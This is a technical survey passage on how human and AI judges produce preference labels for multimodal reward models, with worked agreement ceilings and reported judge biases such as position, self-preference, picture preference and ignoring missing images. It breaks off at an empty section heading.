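Storing every answer costs almost nothing, and researchers can still calculate the majority later without losing the individual answers. Training on the majority makes sense for spelling errors and extra fingers. When annotators disagree about beauty or harm, the split is part of the result, and the developer should also record enough about the annotators to check whether the disagreement varies with age, gender or culture.

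### The highest score a judge can reach

If some of the human labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect judge cannot match 100% of them.

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that three annotators each find it 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two of them agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The majority is right if at least two of the three are right:

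0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

A perfect judge would therefore match 89.6% of the majority labels, and its other 10.4% would count as errors. Against the label of a single annotator, it would score only 80%. For a judge that is right with probability q, the expected score against the majority is:

0.896 × q + 0.104 × (1 − q)

The first part covers cases in which the judge and the majority are both right, and the second covers cases in which both are wrong. This gives the following scores:

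| Who takes the test | How often they are right | Match with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three annotators | 80% | 84.0% |
| An equally good outsider | 80% | 73.8% |
| A better judge | 90% | 81.7% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 89.6% |

The annotator scores 10 points higher than an equally good outsider because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. An annotator is in the minority only if both of the others disagree, which happens 16% of the time. An annotator who is right 80% of the time can therefore outscore a judge who is right 90% of the time. To compare people and AI judges fairly, researchers should test both against labels from a separate group of annotators.

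Adding annotators raises the maximum agreement a judge can reach. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge would match 94.2% of majority labels from five people and 98.0% from nine.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose all annotators give the right answer on 36% of pairs and flip a coin on the other 64%. Two annotators still agree on 68% of pairs. But the majority vote on the hard pairs is no better than a coin flip, so a judge that always gives the right answer would match only 68% of the majority labels, no matter how many annotators vote.

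Three annotators would all agree on 52% of pairs whether every pair were equally hard or some were easy and the rest were coin flips, so their agreement rate cannot distinguish the two situations. Nine annotators would all agree on 13% of pairs in the first situation and 36% in the second. A developer who wants to know the ceiling should therefore collect many labels for at least a sample of the test pairs.

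In the second situation, keeping only unanimous pairs helps less than it seems. With three annotators, 31% of the unanimous pairs would be coin flips that happened to match, so a perfect judge would score about 85%.

A judge can also exceed the supposed ceiling by making the same mistakes as the annotators. If the annotators miss the wrong time on the clock, an AI judge that also misses it gets credit, while one that detects it loses a point.

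## How AI models produce preference labels

A developer's program gets a preference label from an AI judge by sending it the original request, the outputs and written instructions, then extracting a verdict from the reply. The judge receives nothing else, so small choices about what the program sends can change the labels. Small choices about how the program reads the reply can also change them.

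### What the judge sees

An AI judge receives the photograph and the texts when it compares captions, and the prompt and the images when it compares generated images. For video, it usually receives a sample of still frames. *Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to label pairs of answers about images, video and audio, and took 32 evenly spaced frames from each video. In a three-minute video, those frames are more than five seconds apart, so an event that lasts half a second has about a 9% chance of appearing in one. If only one answer mentions a glass falling off a table, the judge may have to guess which answer is right.

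Fine detail can disappear too, because many vision-language models shrink images before processing them. LLaVA-RLHF, an early model of this kind, came in versions that took images 224 or 336 pixels wide. Shrinking a photograph from 1,344 pixels wide to 336 reduces lettering 16 pixels tall to 4 pixels, which is too small to read. Newer models accept larger images, but a misspelled sign can still become illegible if the developer shrinks images to save money.

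*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models for images and video don't receive the soundtrack, so they cannot tell whether a dog on screen barks or meows. The paper's own judge receives the video and sound of both clips it compares.

A judge can also receive too much information. The *RAVEN-Eval* (2026) prompt for comparing two videos has a slot for the name of the model that made each one. The comparison isn't blind unless the developer fills these slots with neutral labels.

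### The instructions

Kong and colleagues prompted the judge to imagine an ideal answer and compare both candidates with it on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. The judge then gives each candidate a whole-number score from 0 to 10, picks the better one or declares a tie, and explains why.

Their scoring guide bases scores on how many criteria an answer fails. Excellent answers get 9 or 10, those with minor issues on one or two criteria get 6 to 8, and those deficient on two or three get 3 to 5. The guide has no score for an answer that fails badly on accuracy alone. A fluent, relevant and harmless description of a cat that isn't in the picture might therefore get a 6 or 7.

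Fixed criteria also leave out what a particular prompt requires. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes criteria for each prompt. If the prompt asks for three dogs on a red sofa, the criteria could include the number of dogs and the colour of the sofa.

### Ratings, lists and pairs

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, compared several ways of asking the same judge to choose among eight images:

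| Question | Messages for eight images | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 8 | Scores are too coarse to separate close images |
| Pick the best of all eight | 1 | The choice depends on the order and on the other images |
| Compare each pair once | 28 | The position of an image can affect the choice |
| Compare each pair in both orders | 56 | Cost |

The list question takes little compute, but adding an irrelevant image can change the judge's choice. When Chang and colleagues showed a judge three images for one prompt, it chose image A. When they added an image made for a different prompt, which the same judge had rated 1.1 out of 10 when shown alone, it switched to image B. The effect appeared in all five judges they tested. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid it because the judge never sees a third image.

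The judge can reply with a score or a choice, but the program can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. A judge would usually write "A" whether it gave A a 55% or a 99% probability, so the written answer alone doesn't show how close the call was. Open models provide these probabilities, but some commercial services do not.

### Asking in both orders

Like people, AI judges can favour an output because of its position in a pair. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* describes this bias as hard to remove through prompting alone, so developers often have the judge compare each pair twice, swapping the order of the outputs the second time.

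In *RAVEN-Eval*, the judge labels the first video in a pair "better", "worse" or "similar". If it prefers video A, it should answer "better" when A comes first and "worse" when A comes second. If it answers "better" in both orders, it has chosen whichever video came first, and the developer can record a tie or discard the pair.

Probabilities can settle some of these cases. Suppose a judge gives image A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Counted as votes, that is one win for each image. Chang and colleagues instead add up the log-odds, the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's:

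ln(0.8 / 0.2) + ln(0.4 / 0.6) = 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98

The sum is positive, so A wins. If being shown first adds a fixed amount to an image's log-odds, that amount cancels out in the sum. In this example the amount would be 0.90, and without it the judge would give A a 62% chance. The correction is less accurate if being shown first helps one image more than the other.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, used order swapping to filter training data. They already knew which output in each pair was supposed to be better, and kept a pair only if the judge picked that output in both orders. This filter would remove every pair if the judge always picked the first output, but would keep about a quarter of them if the judge guessed at random. Like the agreement filters for human labels, it tends to remove close pairs.

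### Repeated answers and panels

An AI judge that writes out its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same question, because it generates its words partly at random. Developers can ask the question several times and take the majority verdict. As with human majority labels, this makes the result more repeatable but doesn't correct a mistake the judge usually makes.

A panel of different models can correct some of these errors. Kong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro score each pair. They averaged the scores if both models chose the same winner, and discarded the pair if the models disagreed or either declared a tie. They discarded 10% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the source of the answers, and kept about 41,000.

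Models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, but the panel was still better than the cheaper option of always labelling the stronger model's answer as the winner. Each pair had one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and in one group of audio pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the weaker model's answer 32% of the time.

### From scores to pairs

Developers can turn an AI judge's scores into preference pairs in the same way as human ratings, and they again have to decide how large a gap counts as a preference. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), which tests how well scoring models match people, treats two videos as tied if their scores differ by 0.05 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Step-Audio-EditX's developers kept only pairs more than 8 points apart on a ten-point scale. Kong and colleagues kept 11,600 pairs with a gap of less than 2 points out of 10.

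*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that can compare and score generated images and videos, as well as answers about them. To make a DPO pair from ten images, the model compares them in five pairs and then scores all ten. The highest-scoring of the five winners becomes the preferred output, and the lowest-scoring of the five losers becomes the rejected one.

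This takes 15 judgments, whereas comparing every pair would take 45. The final two images may never have been compared directly, but each has passed two tests. An image that won only because its opponent was terrible is unlikely to score highest among the winners.

### The first systems

*Silkie* (Li, Xie et al., 2023) introduced VLFeedback, an early large dataset of AI preference labels for answers about images. For each of about 80,000 prompts, four models drawn from a pool of 12 each wrote an answer. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. The researchers averaged the three ratings, formed up to six pairs of answers per prompt and dropped ties. They used the pairs to train a model, also called Silkie.

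Averaging the three ratings can let a less faithful answer win. An answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33 and beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4. GPT-4V was also one of the 12 models in the pool, so it sometimes rated its own answers. Its answers received an average rating of 4.70, compared with 3.98 for the next best model. GPT-4V was probably the strongest of the 12, but the researchers acknowledge that it may also have favoured its own style.

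Three people compared the answers in 100 randomly chosen pairs, and GPT-4V agreed with them 83.1% of the time on average. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) repeated the check for an expanded dataset, using 200 pairs. GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. With samples this small, the difference between the two figures could be due to chance, but the second is more informative because it can be compared with the agreement between people.

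The expanded dataset had 82,400 prompts and 399,400 pairs. Four answers to every prompt would give at least 494,000 pairs, so about a fifth or more are missing, presumably because of ties. To save money, the researchers put all four answers and all three criteria into one message. This cost about 0.4 cents per prompt, or roughly $330 in total, but each answer's ratings could then depend on the other three answers.

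*Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) applied a similar method to generated images. For the VisionPrefer dataset, GPT-4V scored four images per prompt on fit to the prompt, beauty, fidelity and harmlessness, and wrote a comment on each. The average score determined the ranking. The paper reports 1.2 million choices on 179,000 prompts, although four images form only six pairs, which would allow at most 1.07 million choices.

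One of their examples shows why such comments need checking. The prompt was for a toy giraffe dancing in a ballet skirt. GPT-4V noted that the giraffe was not wearing a ballet skirt when it commented on the image's fit to the prompt, but described the giraffe as dancing in one when it commented on the same image's harmlessness.

### Counting false claims

Judging a long answer as a whole is hard, especially for a smaller open model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, divided the task into questions that such a model can answer:

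1. The model in training answers the same prompt several times, with the same settings but a different random seed. The answers have a similar style, so they differ mainly in content.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. The program turns each claim into a yes/no question. An open vision-language model looks at the image, and the program reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
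4. The program rejects a claim if "no" is more probable. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
5. The answer with the higher score becomes the winner. Equal scores produce no pair, and the researchers kept at most two pairs per prompt.

Suppose a photograph shows a market stall with a brown dog under the table. Caption A reads "A man in a green apron sells oranges and lemons under a striped awning while a black dog sleeps below the table." Caption B reads "A man sells fruit at a market stall." The judge might give these invented probabilities:

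| Caption | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the man wearing a green apron? | 94% | 6% |
| A | Is he selling oranges? | 97% | 3% |
| A | Is he selling lemons? | 92% | 8% |
| A | Is the awning striped? | 89% | 11% |
| A | Is a dog sleeping below the table? | 95% | 5% |
| A | Is the dog black? | 31% | 69% |
| B | Is a man selling fruit? | 98% | 2% |
| B | Is he at a market stall? | 97% | 3% |

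Caption A has one rejected claim and scores −1. Caption B has none and scores 0, so it wins, even though A contains five correct details and B only two.

This scoring rule favours short answers even when they are no more accurate. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of rejection, regardless of answer length. An answer with two claims will then beat one with ten claims 58% of the time, lose 7% of the time and tie otherwise. Ties produce no preference pair, so the short answer wins 89% of the pairs.

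Yu, Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs with very short winners until winners and losers differed by less than one word on average. This keeps the model from learning that shorter answers are generally better. But useful detail still doesn't raise the score, so a vague answer can beat an informative one of the same length.

Human checkers agreed with 96.7% of the pairs, compared with 66.7% when the judge gave each answer a single overall score. The standard was lenient, because ties counted as correct. The method also takes a lot of computing. For the smaller of the two models, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight graphics processors, while training took six.

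### Judges that give reasons first

Many judges from 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used three stages to train a version of UnifiedReward to do this. They first taught it the format with a small number of examples written by GPT-4o. They then had it judge a large set of labelled pairs and trained it on its own reasoning wherever its verdict was right. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the pairs it got wrong, giving one point for the correct format and one for the correct verdict.

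None of these stages checks whether the reasons are true. A judge that guesses between two images will be right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever reasons it gave.

Huang, Tu and colleagues used a stricter filter for VA-Judger. Annotators compared 9,146 pairs of clips and marked which criteria had decided their choice. Both clips in a pair were made by the same model from the same prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored both clips on each criterion and explained its scores. The researchers kept a response only if it chose the same clip as the annotator and gave that clip a higher score on every marked criterion. Just under half of the responses passed. For easier pairs, the researchers used Gemini's verdicts without human labels, because Gemini had agreed with people much more often on these in a pilot study.

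Kong and colleagues also rewarded their own judge, Omni-RRM, for the reasons it gave. A program checks that the judge has written something about each of the five criteria and that comparative words such as "better" and "worse" support its verdict. A judge could pass both checks with a false description of the image.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tried to make the verdict depend more on the image. It cites evidence that vision-language models pay less attention to an image as they write more text, so a verdict at the end of a long explanation may depend mostly on the text. The judge therefore describes the images first. It then lists the claims in each answer, checks them against its descriptions, compares the answers on each criterion and gives two different scores from 1 to 10.

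Even without training, this format raised a base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 pairs of edited images. On 500 pairs about visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

During training, the judge also earned a point if its verdict reversed correctly when the program swapped the order of the answers. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge picked answer A about twice as often as answer B, although each was the right choice equally often. Afterwards, it picked them about equally often.

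In the swap test, the program keeps the judge's descriptions and claims, exchanges the labels A and B, and has the judge redo only the comparison and the scores. The test would not detect an effect of position on the descriptions. The judge also checks claims against its own descriptions, so it may miss an error about something it never described. RLAIF-V avoids this problem by giving the model the image with each question.

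### Labels a model makes for its own training

A model can also produce labels without help from people or a stronger model. In one RLAIF-V experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model checked the claims in its own answers. This can work because checking one claim is easier than writing a full description without mistakes.

Lin and colleagues used a model to make training data for a judge based on the same model. For captions, the model wrote two descriptions of an image, then altered one to include errors. In one example, a downtown area with glass skyscrapers became a suburb with brick colonial buildings. They labelled the unaltered description as better without checking either one against the image. Such labels are usually right, but the unaltered description can contain errors too, and changes this large are easier to spot than most real mistakes.

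For questions with short answers, the model answered each question many times. The most common answer became the winner if it appeared at least five times, and a random different answer became the loser. This works when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If it tends to miscount the people in a crowd in the same way, the wrong number becomes the winner, and the judge learns to choose it.

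## How closely AI judges match people

AI judges do almost as well as people on some questions, such as which of two recordings has the faster speaker, but little better than guessing on others. They also tend to be biased, for example towards answers with pictures or towards their own captions.

### Scores on images and text

Multimodal RewardBench 2 provides the broadest comparison, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks. The newest judge Hu and colleagues tested on it, Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, matched the human label 76.3% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

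| Judge | Generated images | Edited images | Text mixed with images | Visual problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% | 59.7% |

In October 2026, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reran the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on the test and got the same average. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so judges built on newer models may well score higher.

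Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from visual problems, where it is 9 points ahead. On the other three tasks the lead is 1 to 4 points, and with 1,000 pairs per task, each score has a margin of error of almost 3 points. Each visual problem pairs a correct, soundly reasoned answer with one that is wrong or has a major reasoning error, so a judge that can solve the problem can pick the better answer. The ability to solve such problems helps much less in predicting which picture people will like.

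The judges saw every pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so a judge that always picked the first output would score 50%. A judge could score 76% by being consistently right on 76% of pairs and consistently wrong on the rest, or by being right in both orders on 52% of pairs and choosing by position on the other 48%. The second judge would be easier to work with, because asking in both orders would reveal which pairs it cannot decide.

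Asking the same judge nine times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models in this experiment, and not at all for Qwen3-VL. Most errors must therefore be ones that a judge repeats.

AI judges matched people less often when both outputs came from the same model, and these pairs matter most for reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro matched people on 79.7% of image pairs from different models, but on 70.4% of those from the same model. The gap was 8 points for edited images and 9 points for text mixed with images.

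Difficulty also varies within a task. For example, a misspelled word is easier to find than a slight change in a face between two photographs. Among the edited images, Gemini 3 Pro matched people on 84.6% of pairs where the request called for a lot of written text, but on only 68.5% of pairs where the editor had to combine several pictures.

Most reward models trained on human labels did worse than the best general-purpose judges. On generated images, ImageReward scored 54.0%, PickScore 58.6% and HPSv3 60.2%. On their own test sets, PickScore had reached 70.5% and HPSv3 76.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that outdated training images are one reason for the lower scores, and the removal of pairs that AI judges found easy must be another.

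Training on human labels still helps. CLIP, the model PickScore started from, scored 51.0% without that training. EditReward, a small reward model for edited images, scored 67.2% on edits of a single picture, about the same as the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B (66.4%) but below GPT-5 (74.3%).

### Answers that contain pictures

Some of the answers to the visual problems consist of text alone, while others include pictures, such as a sketch made while working out the solution. When a pair contained one answer of each kind, every judge except one small open model did much better if the right choice was the answer with the picture:

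| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer has a picture | Accuracy when the better answer is text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80–82% | 18–19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82–93% | 10–14% |
| GPT-5 | 88–89% | 37–40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79–84% | 43–58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85–87% | 67–72% |

The ranges cover pairs with a wrong answer and pairs with only faulty reasoning. With only 297 mixed pairs in all, individual figures are uncertain by several points, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

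GPT-4.1 chose the answer with a picture about 85% of the time when that answer was better. When that answer was worse, GPT-4.1 still chose it about 88% of the time, assuming it never declared a tie. Its verdicts on these pairs therefore contained almost no information about quality, and a model trained on them would learn to add a picture to every answer, whether or not the picture was useful. Gemini 3 Pro chose the answer with a picture about 86% of the time when it was better and 30% of the time when it was worse, so it is also biased toward pictures but judges mostly by content.

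It is unclear whether people share this bias, because the annotators checked the reasoning in one answer at a time and never chose between an answer with a picture and one without. People who saw both side by side might also be impressed by a neat diagram.

### Scores that ignore the evidence

A judge that looks at the evidence should change its score when the evidence disappears. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested this with 26 models. Each judge first scored an answer about an image from 1 to 10. The researchers then replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or swapped in an unrelated image or question, and had the judge score the same answer again. They measured the drop as a share of the largest drop possible:

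drop = (first score − second score) / (first score − 1)

If the score falls from 9 to 5, the drop is 4 / 8 = 0.5. A judge whose score stays the same gets 0, and one whose score falls to the minimum gets 1.

| What changed | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Average of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| No question | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
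| Black image and no question | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated image | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated question | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A drop of 0.20 means that an answer GPT-5.1 had scored 9 would still get 7.4 with no question or image to judge it by. Nearly all the judges detected when an answer did not fit the question, which they can do from the text alone, but many did not check whether it fitted the image. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 show that not all AI judges have this weakness.

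These judges had to give a number even when no sensible number existed, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with an option to decline. GPT-5 mini declined 87% of the time when both the question and the image were missing. When only the image was black, it declined just 9% of the time, so a clear question and a fluent answer were usually enough for it to give a score.

Instructions can reduce the problem. When the prompt told GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, the image and the answer in turn, its drop for black images rose from 0.11 to 0.37. The same prompt made its scores slightly less stable under harmless changes, such as adjusting an image's brightness. Developers can also include a few black images in each batch, which would reveal both a judge that ignores the images and a program that fails to send them.

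Lee and colleagues did not run these tests on people, but an annotator would probably notice a black image. In a smaller experiment with 200 examples, they tested whether judges favoured longer answers or answers in a particular position, two biases that Broukhim and colleagues had also found in people. Some judges changed their choice when the order of the two answers changed. Judges made even more errors when one answer was a copy of the other with filler added, often preferring the padded copy.

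Models that process both video and sound can also use evidence from the wrong source. *Devils in Question Relay* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording that contains only speech while a piano is visible on screen. When asked about the sound, a model reports piano music. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B could distinguish questions about sound from questions about the picture in 99.85% of cases, using the question alone, so misunderstanding the question does not explain such errors. Adjusting models' internal processing to favour the relevant source raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points on one test. The paper studied models that answer questions, not judges, but a judge with this fault could accept a caption that describes music missing from the recording.

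### Judges that prefer their own captions

In tests by Lee and colleagues, AI judges tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers. That alone does not prove bias, because a strong model may write better answers.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models each captioned the same 4,500 photographs, and each then scored all 54,000 captions. If a model's captions are good, the other 11 judges should score them highly too. The researchers adjusted for how generous each judge is, then measured, in standard deviations, how much higher each judge scored its own captions than the 12 judges did on average.

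All 12 models had a positive self-preference value, both with and without human-written reference captions. Without any self-preference, about half of the values should have been negative. When the judges had no reference captions, the values ranged from 0.86 to 3.03, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3. These values do not measure the size of the bias in points, because a small difference in points gives a high value if the other judges agree closely.

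In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption, which described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most other judges scored this caption below their own averages.

The bias can extend to related models. Among four judges built on Qwen models, 9 of the 12 values measuring bias toward one another's captions were positive. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models whose developers had reused parts of its training data or design. A panel of judges from one family would therefore keep some of the bias.

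Koyama and colleagues combined five models, mostly from different families, into a panel and weighted their scores to fit human ratings. The panel's bias value was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one dataset (0.564 against 0.561) and lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). A panel of only GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, which has a strong bias of its own, had a bias value of 1.31, worse than GPT-4o alone.

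The researchers did not test whether people favor their own work. Most annotators never judge their own work, so human labels usually avoid this bias. It could arise when annotators rewrite captions and then compare their versions with someone else's.

### Typical pictures with a mistake

Roy and colleagues tested whether judges prefer a familiar-looking picture to a correct one. One of their prompts describes a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other prompts ask for an object or a person, and for people the "typical" image follows a social stereotype.

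The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge scored the correct image higher, next to the share in which most of the human annotators chose it:

| | Animals | Objects | Persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 54% | 51% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |

Equal scores counted as failures, so a judge that gave every image the same score would get 0%. GPT-5's figures near 50% may therefore mean that it failed to notice many of the mistakes, not that it preferred the typical image. Ties should be very rare for PickScore because its scores are so fine-grained, so it must have preferred the wrong image in about two thirds of pairs, which is a real bias.

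PickScore was trained on people's choices, yet the annotators in this test mostly chose correctly. They were asked which image matched the prompt better, whereas the Pick-a-Pic users whose choices trained PickScore picked the image they preferred. Someone who typed "animal" into an image generator might well prefer a cat to a cockroach, even if the cat image had the wrong number of branches.

The human majority failed to choose the correct image much less often than the AI judges did, and in some of those cases the majority may have voted for neither image.

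### Louder, happier and wordier speech

For speech, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested judges and people with the same kinds of changes. They altered one property of a recording at a time and asked which version was better. Five judges compared the pairs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 15 listeners judged a sample of 60. A tie counts as half a vote:

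| Altered version | Judges who preferred it | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 58% | 61% |
| Wordier sentence with the same meaning | 71% | 55% |
| Happy voice instead of a neutral one | 53% | 41% |
| Sad voice instead of a neutral one | 40% | 22% |

People liked the louder version at least as much as the AI judges did, so replacing the judges with human annotators would not remove this bias. Setting all recordings to the same volume beforehand would remove it.

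The preference for wordier sentences appears mainly in the AI judges, since the result for people could be chance. Length alone does not explain it. When Huo and colleagues lengthened the short version with silence, the judges preferred it only 41% of the time, and when they lengthened it by repeating the speech, only 46%. This bias matters for a voice assistant that generates its own wording, because training on the judges' labels would teach it to say simple things in a complicated way. It does not matter when a developer compares two readings of the same text.

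AI judges and people both preferred a neutral voice to a sad one, but people did so more strongly. People also leaned towards a neutral voice over a happy one, while three of the five AI judges clearly favoured the happy one. People judged only 12 to 18 pairs for each change, so their exact percentages are uncertain.

Four of the five judges that compared pairs of recordings also scored recordings individually, and those scores showed little or no preference for louder speech. Comparing two recordings directly makes small differences easier to notice, including ones that should not affect the judgment.

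The judges' written explanations do little to reveal these biases. One judge's verdicts changed with the volume, but its explanations never included words such as "loud" or "quiet". They mostly referred to general qualities such as naturalness and clarity, whichever property had changed.

### When the test resembles the training data

A reward model or judge can also get a high score because its training data included test pairs, which is called contamination. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs are in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 65% of the others. Its overall score is 72.5%, so it appears better than a rival that scores 70% on both groups, although the rival is more accurate on new pairs.

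Contamination can happen by accident because developers of training sets and test sets often draw on the same public collections. VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of answers about images, has a section on hallucination, which RLAIF-V's training pairs also address. Anyone who trains on one and tests on the other should look for shared pairs and report the score without them. Li and colleagues found no prompts shared between their training data and their three tests, and a 0.1% overlap in images with one of the tests.

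Using a test to make design decisions is a milder form of the same problem. Li and colleagues built a small reward model on top of Qwen3-VL without human preference labels. It learned to score an ordinary caption above an altered copy, such as one in which a red fence became blue. But they used one labelled test, the original Multimodal RewardBench, to decide which layer of Qwen3-VL to read from, so they do not treat the score on that test as evidence that the model works on new data. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use in the design, the largest version of their model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points.

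A model can learn the pattern of a test even when its training data contains none of the test pairs. Roy and colleagues trained a scorer on 12,000 pairs like those in their test, and it chose the correct image in 91% to 98% of test pairs, more often than the human majority did. This shows that the scorer can find this kind of mistake, but not that it judges images better than people do.

A clean test score may still be a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. Hu and colleagues had several judges choose the best of eight outputs, and the judges with higher scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2 generally chose better ones. When GPT-5 chose, the image generator FLUX's score on a separate test rose from 73% to 79%. Li and colleagues did not find such a link among their own reward models. Two that were trained on different parts of the altered captions had similar scores on the main test but differed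 by 6.4 points at recognising hallucinations. The findings are compatible if a benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones but cannot rank similar ones.

### Where AI judges come close to people

A judge's accuracy is easiest to interpret next to the accuracy of people on the same questions. Jeon and colleagues give both for their pairs of voice recordings, where a tie can be the right answer to four of the five questions. Their best judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model than those at the top of the image tests. It was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for people, but most of the difference comes from ties:

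| Question | Gemini, one recording fits better | People, one recording fits better | Gemini, tie | People, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 88.9% | 91.0% | – | – |
| Man's or woman's voice | 84.9% | 86.0% | 43.4% | 75.3% |
| Stressed word | 82.3% | 95.3% | 19.3% | 76.0% |
| Speaking style | 79.0% | 86.0% | 18.0% | 85.3% |
| Speaker's age | 77.5% | 66.7% | 35.5% | 38.7% |

When one recording fitted the instruction better, Gemini was nearly as accurate as people on three questions, more accurate on age, and much less accurate on stressed words. When the two recordings were equally good or equally bad, it usually still picked a winner. GPT-4o's audio version recognised only 3.8% of ties in speaking style. People judged 250 of the 5,175 pairs, so the comparison is approximate, but sampling error could not explain such large gaps on ties.

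Labels from such judges will contain many preferences where none should exist. Showing the judge each pair in both orders can reveal some of them. When judging speaking style, Gemini was right 83.8% of the time if both speakers said the same words and 36.6% of the time if they said different words, while people did equally well in both cases. Developers who want labels for style can easily avoid this problem by comparing recordings of the same sentence.

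By 2024, the AI judge used for VLFeedback agreed with people on answers about images 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with one another. On Roy and colleagues' image pairs, GPT-5 agreed with the human majority much less than two people agreed with each other. The average kappa between two people was 0.65 to 0.71, depending on the subject, while the kappa between GPT-5 and the human majority was only 0.11 to 0.27. The figures for people include partial credit for ties, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

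Multimodal RewardBench 2 doesn't allow an equally direct comparison for images, because the same people produced its human score and set its labels. Gemini 3 Pro's 70% on images from the same generator could therefore be close to what a new annotator would score, or well below it.

Current evidence suggests that AI judges agree with people most when two outputs clearly differ on a checkable fact, such as the speed of a voice or the wording of a sign. They are much less reliable when the right answer is a tie or the correct picture looks unusual. When two outputs are similarly beautiful, people also often disagree with each other, so a developer would need new annotators to compare the same pairs to find out whether the AI judge is any less reliable than a person.

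## Training on human, AI and mixed labels

High agreement with people does not guarantee that an AI judge's labels will train a good model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the RLAIF-V method of counting false claims, trained the same model on equal amounts of data from different judges. People agreed with 92.3% of the pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V had rated, and with 90.0% of the pairs from a small open judge that checked claims one at a time. But 37.9% of the descriptions from the model trained on the GPT-4V pairs mentioned objects that weren't in the picture, compared with 33.0% from the model trained on the open judge's pairs. Developers therefore also need to compare the models trained on each source of labels.

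### The same pairs, labelled by people or by AI

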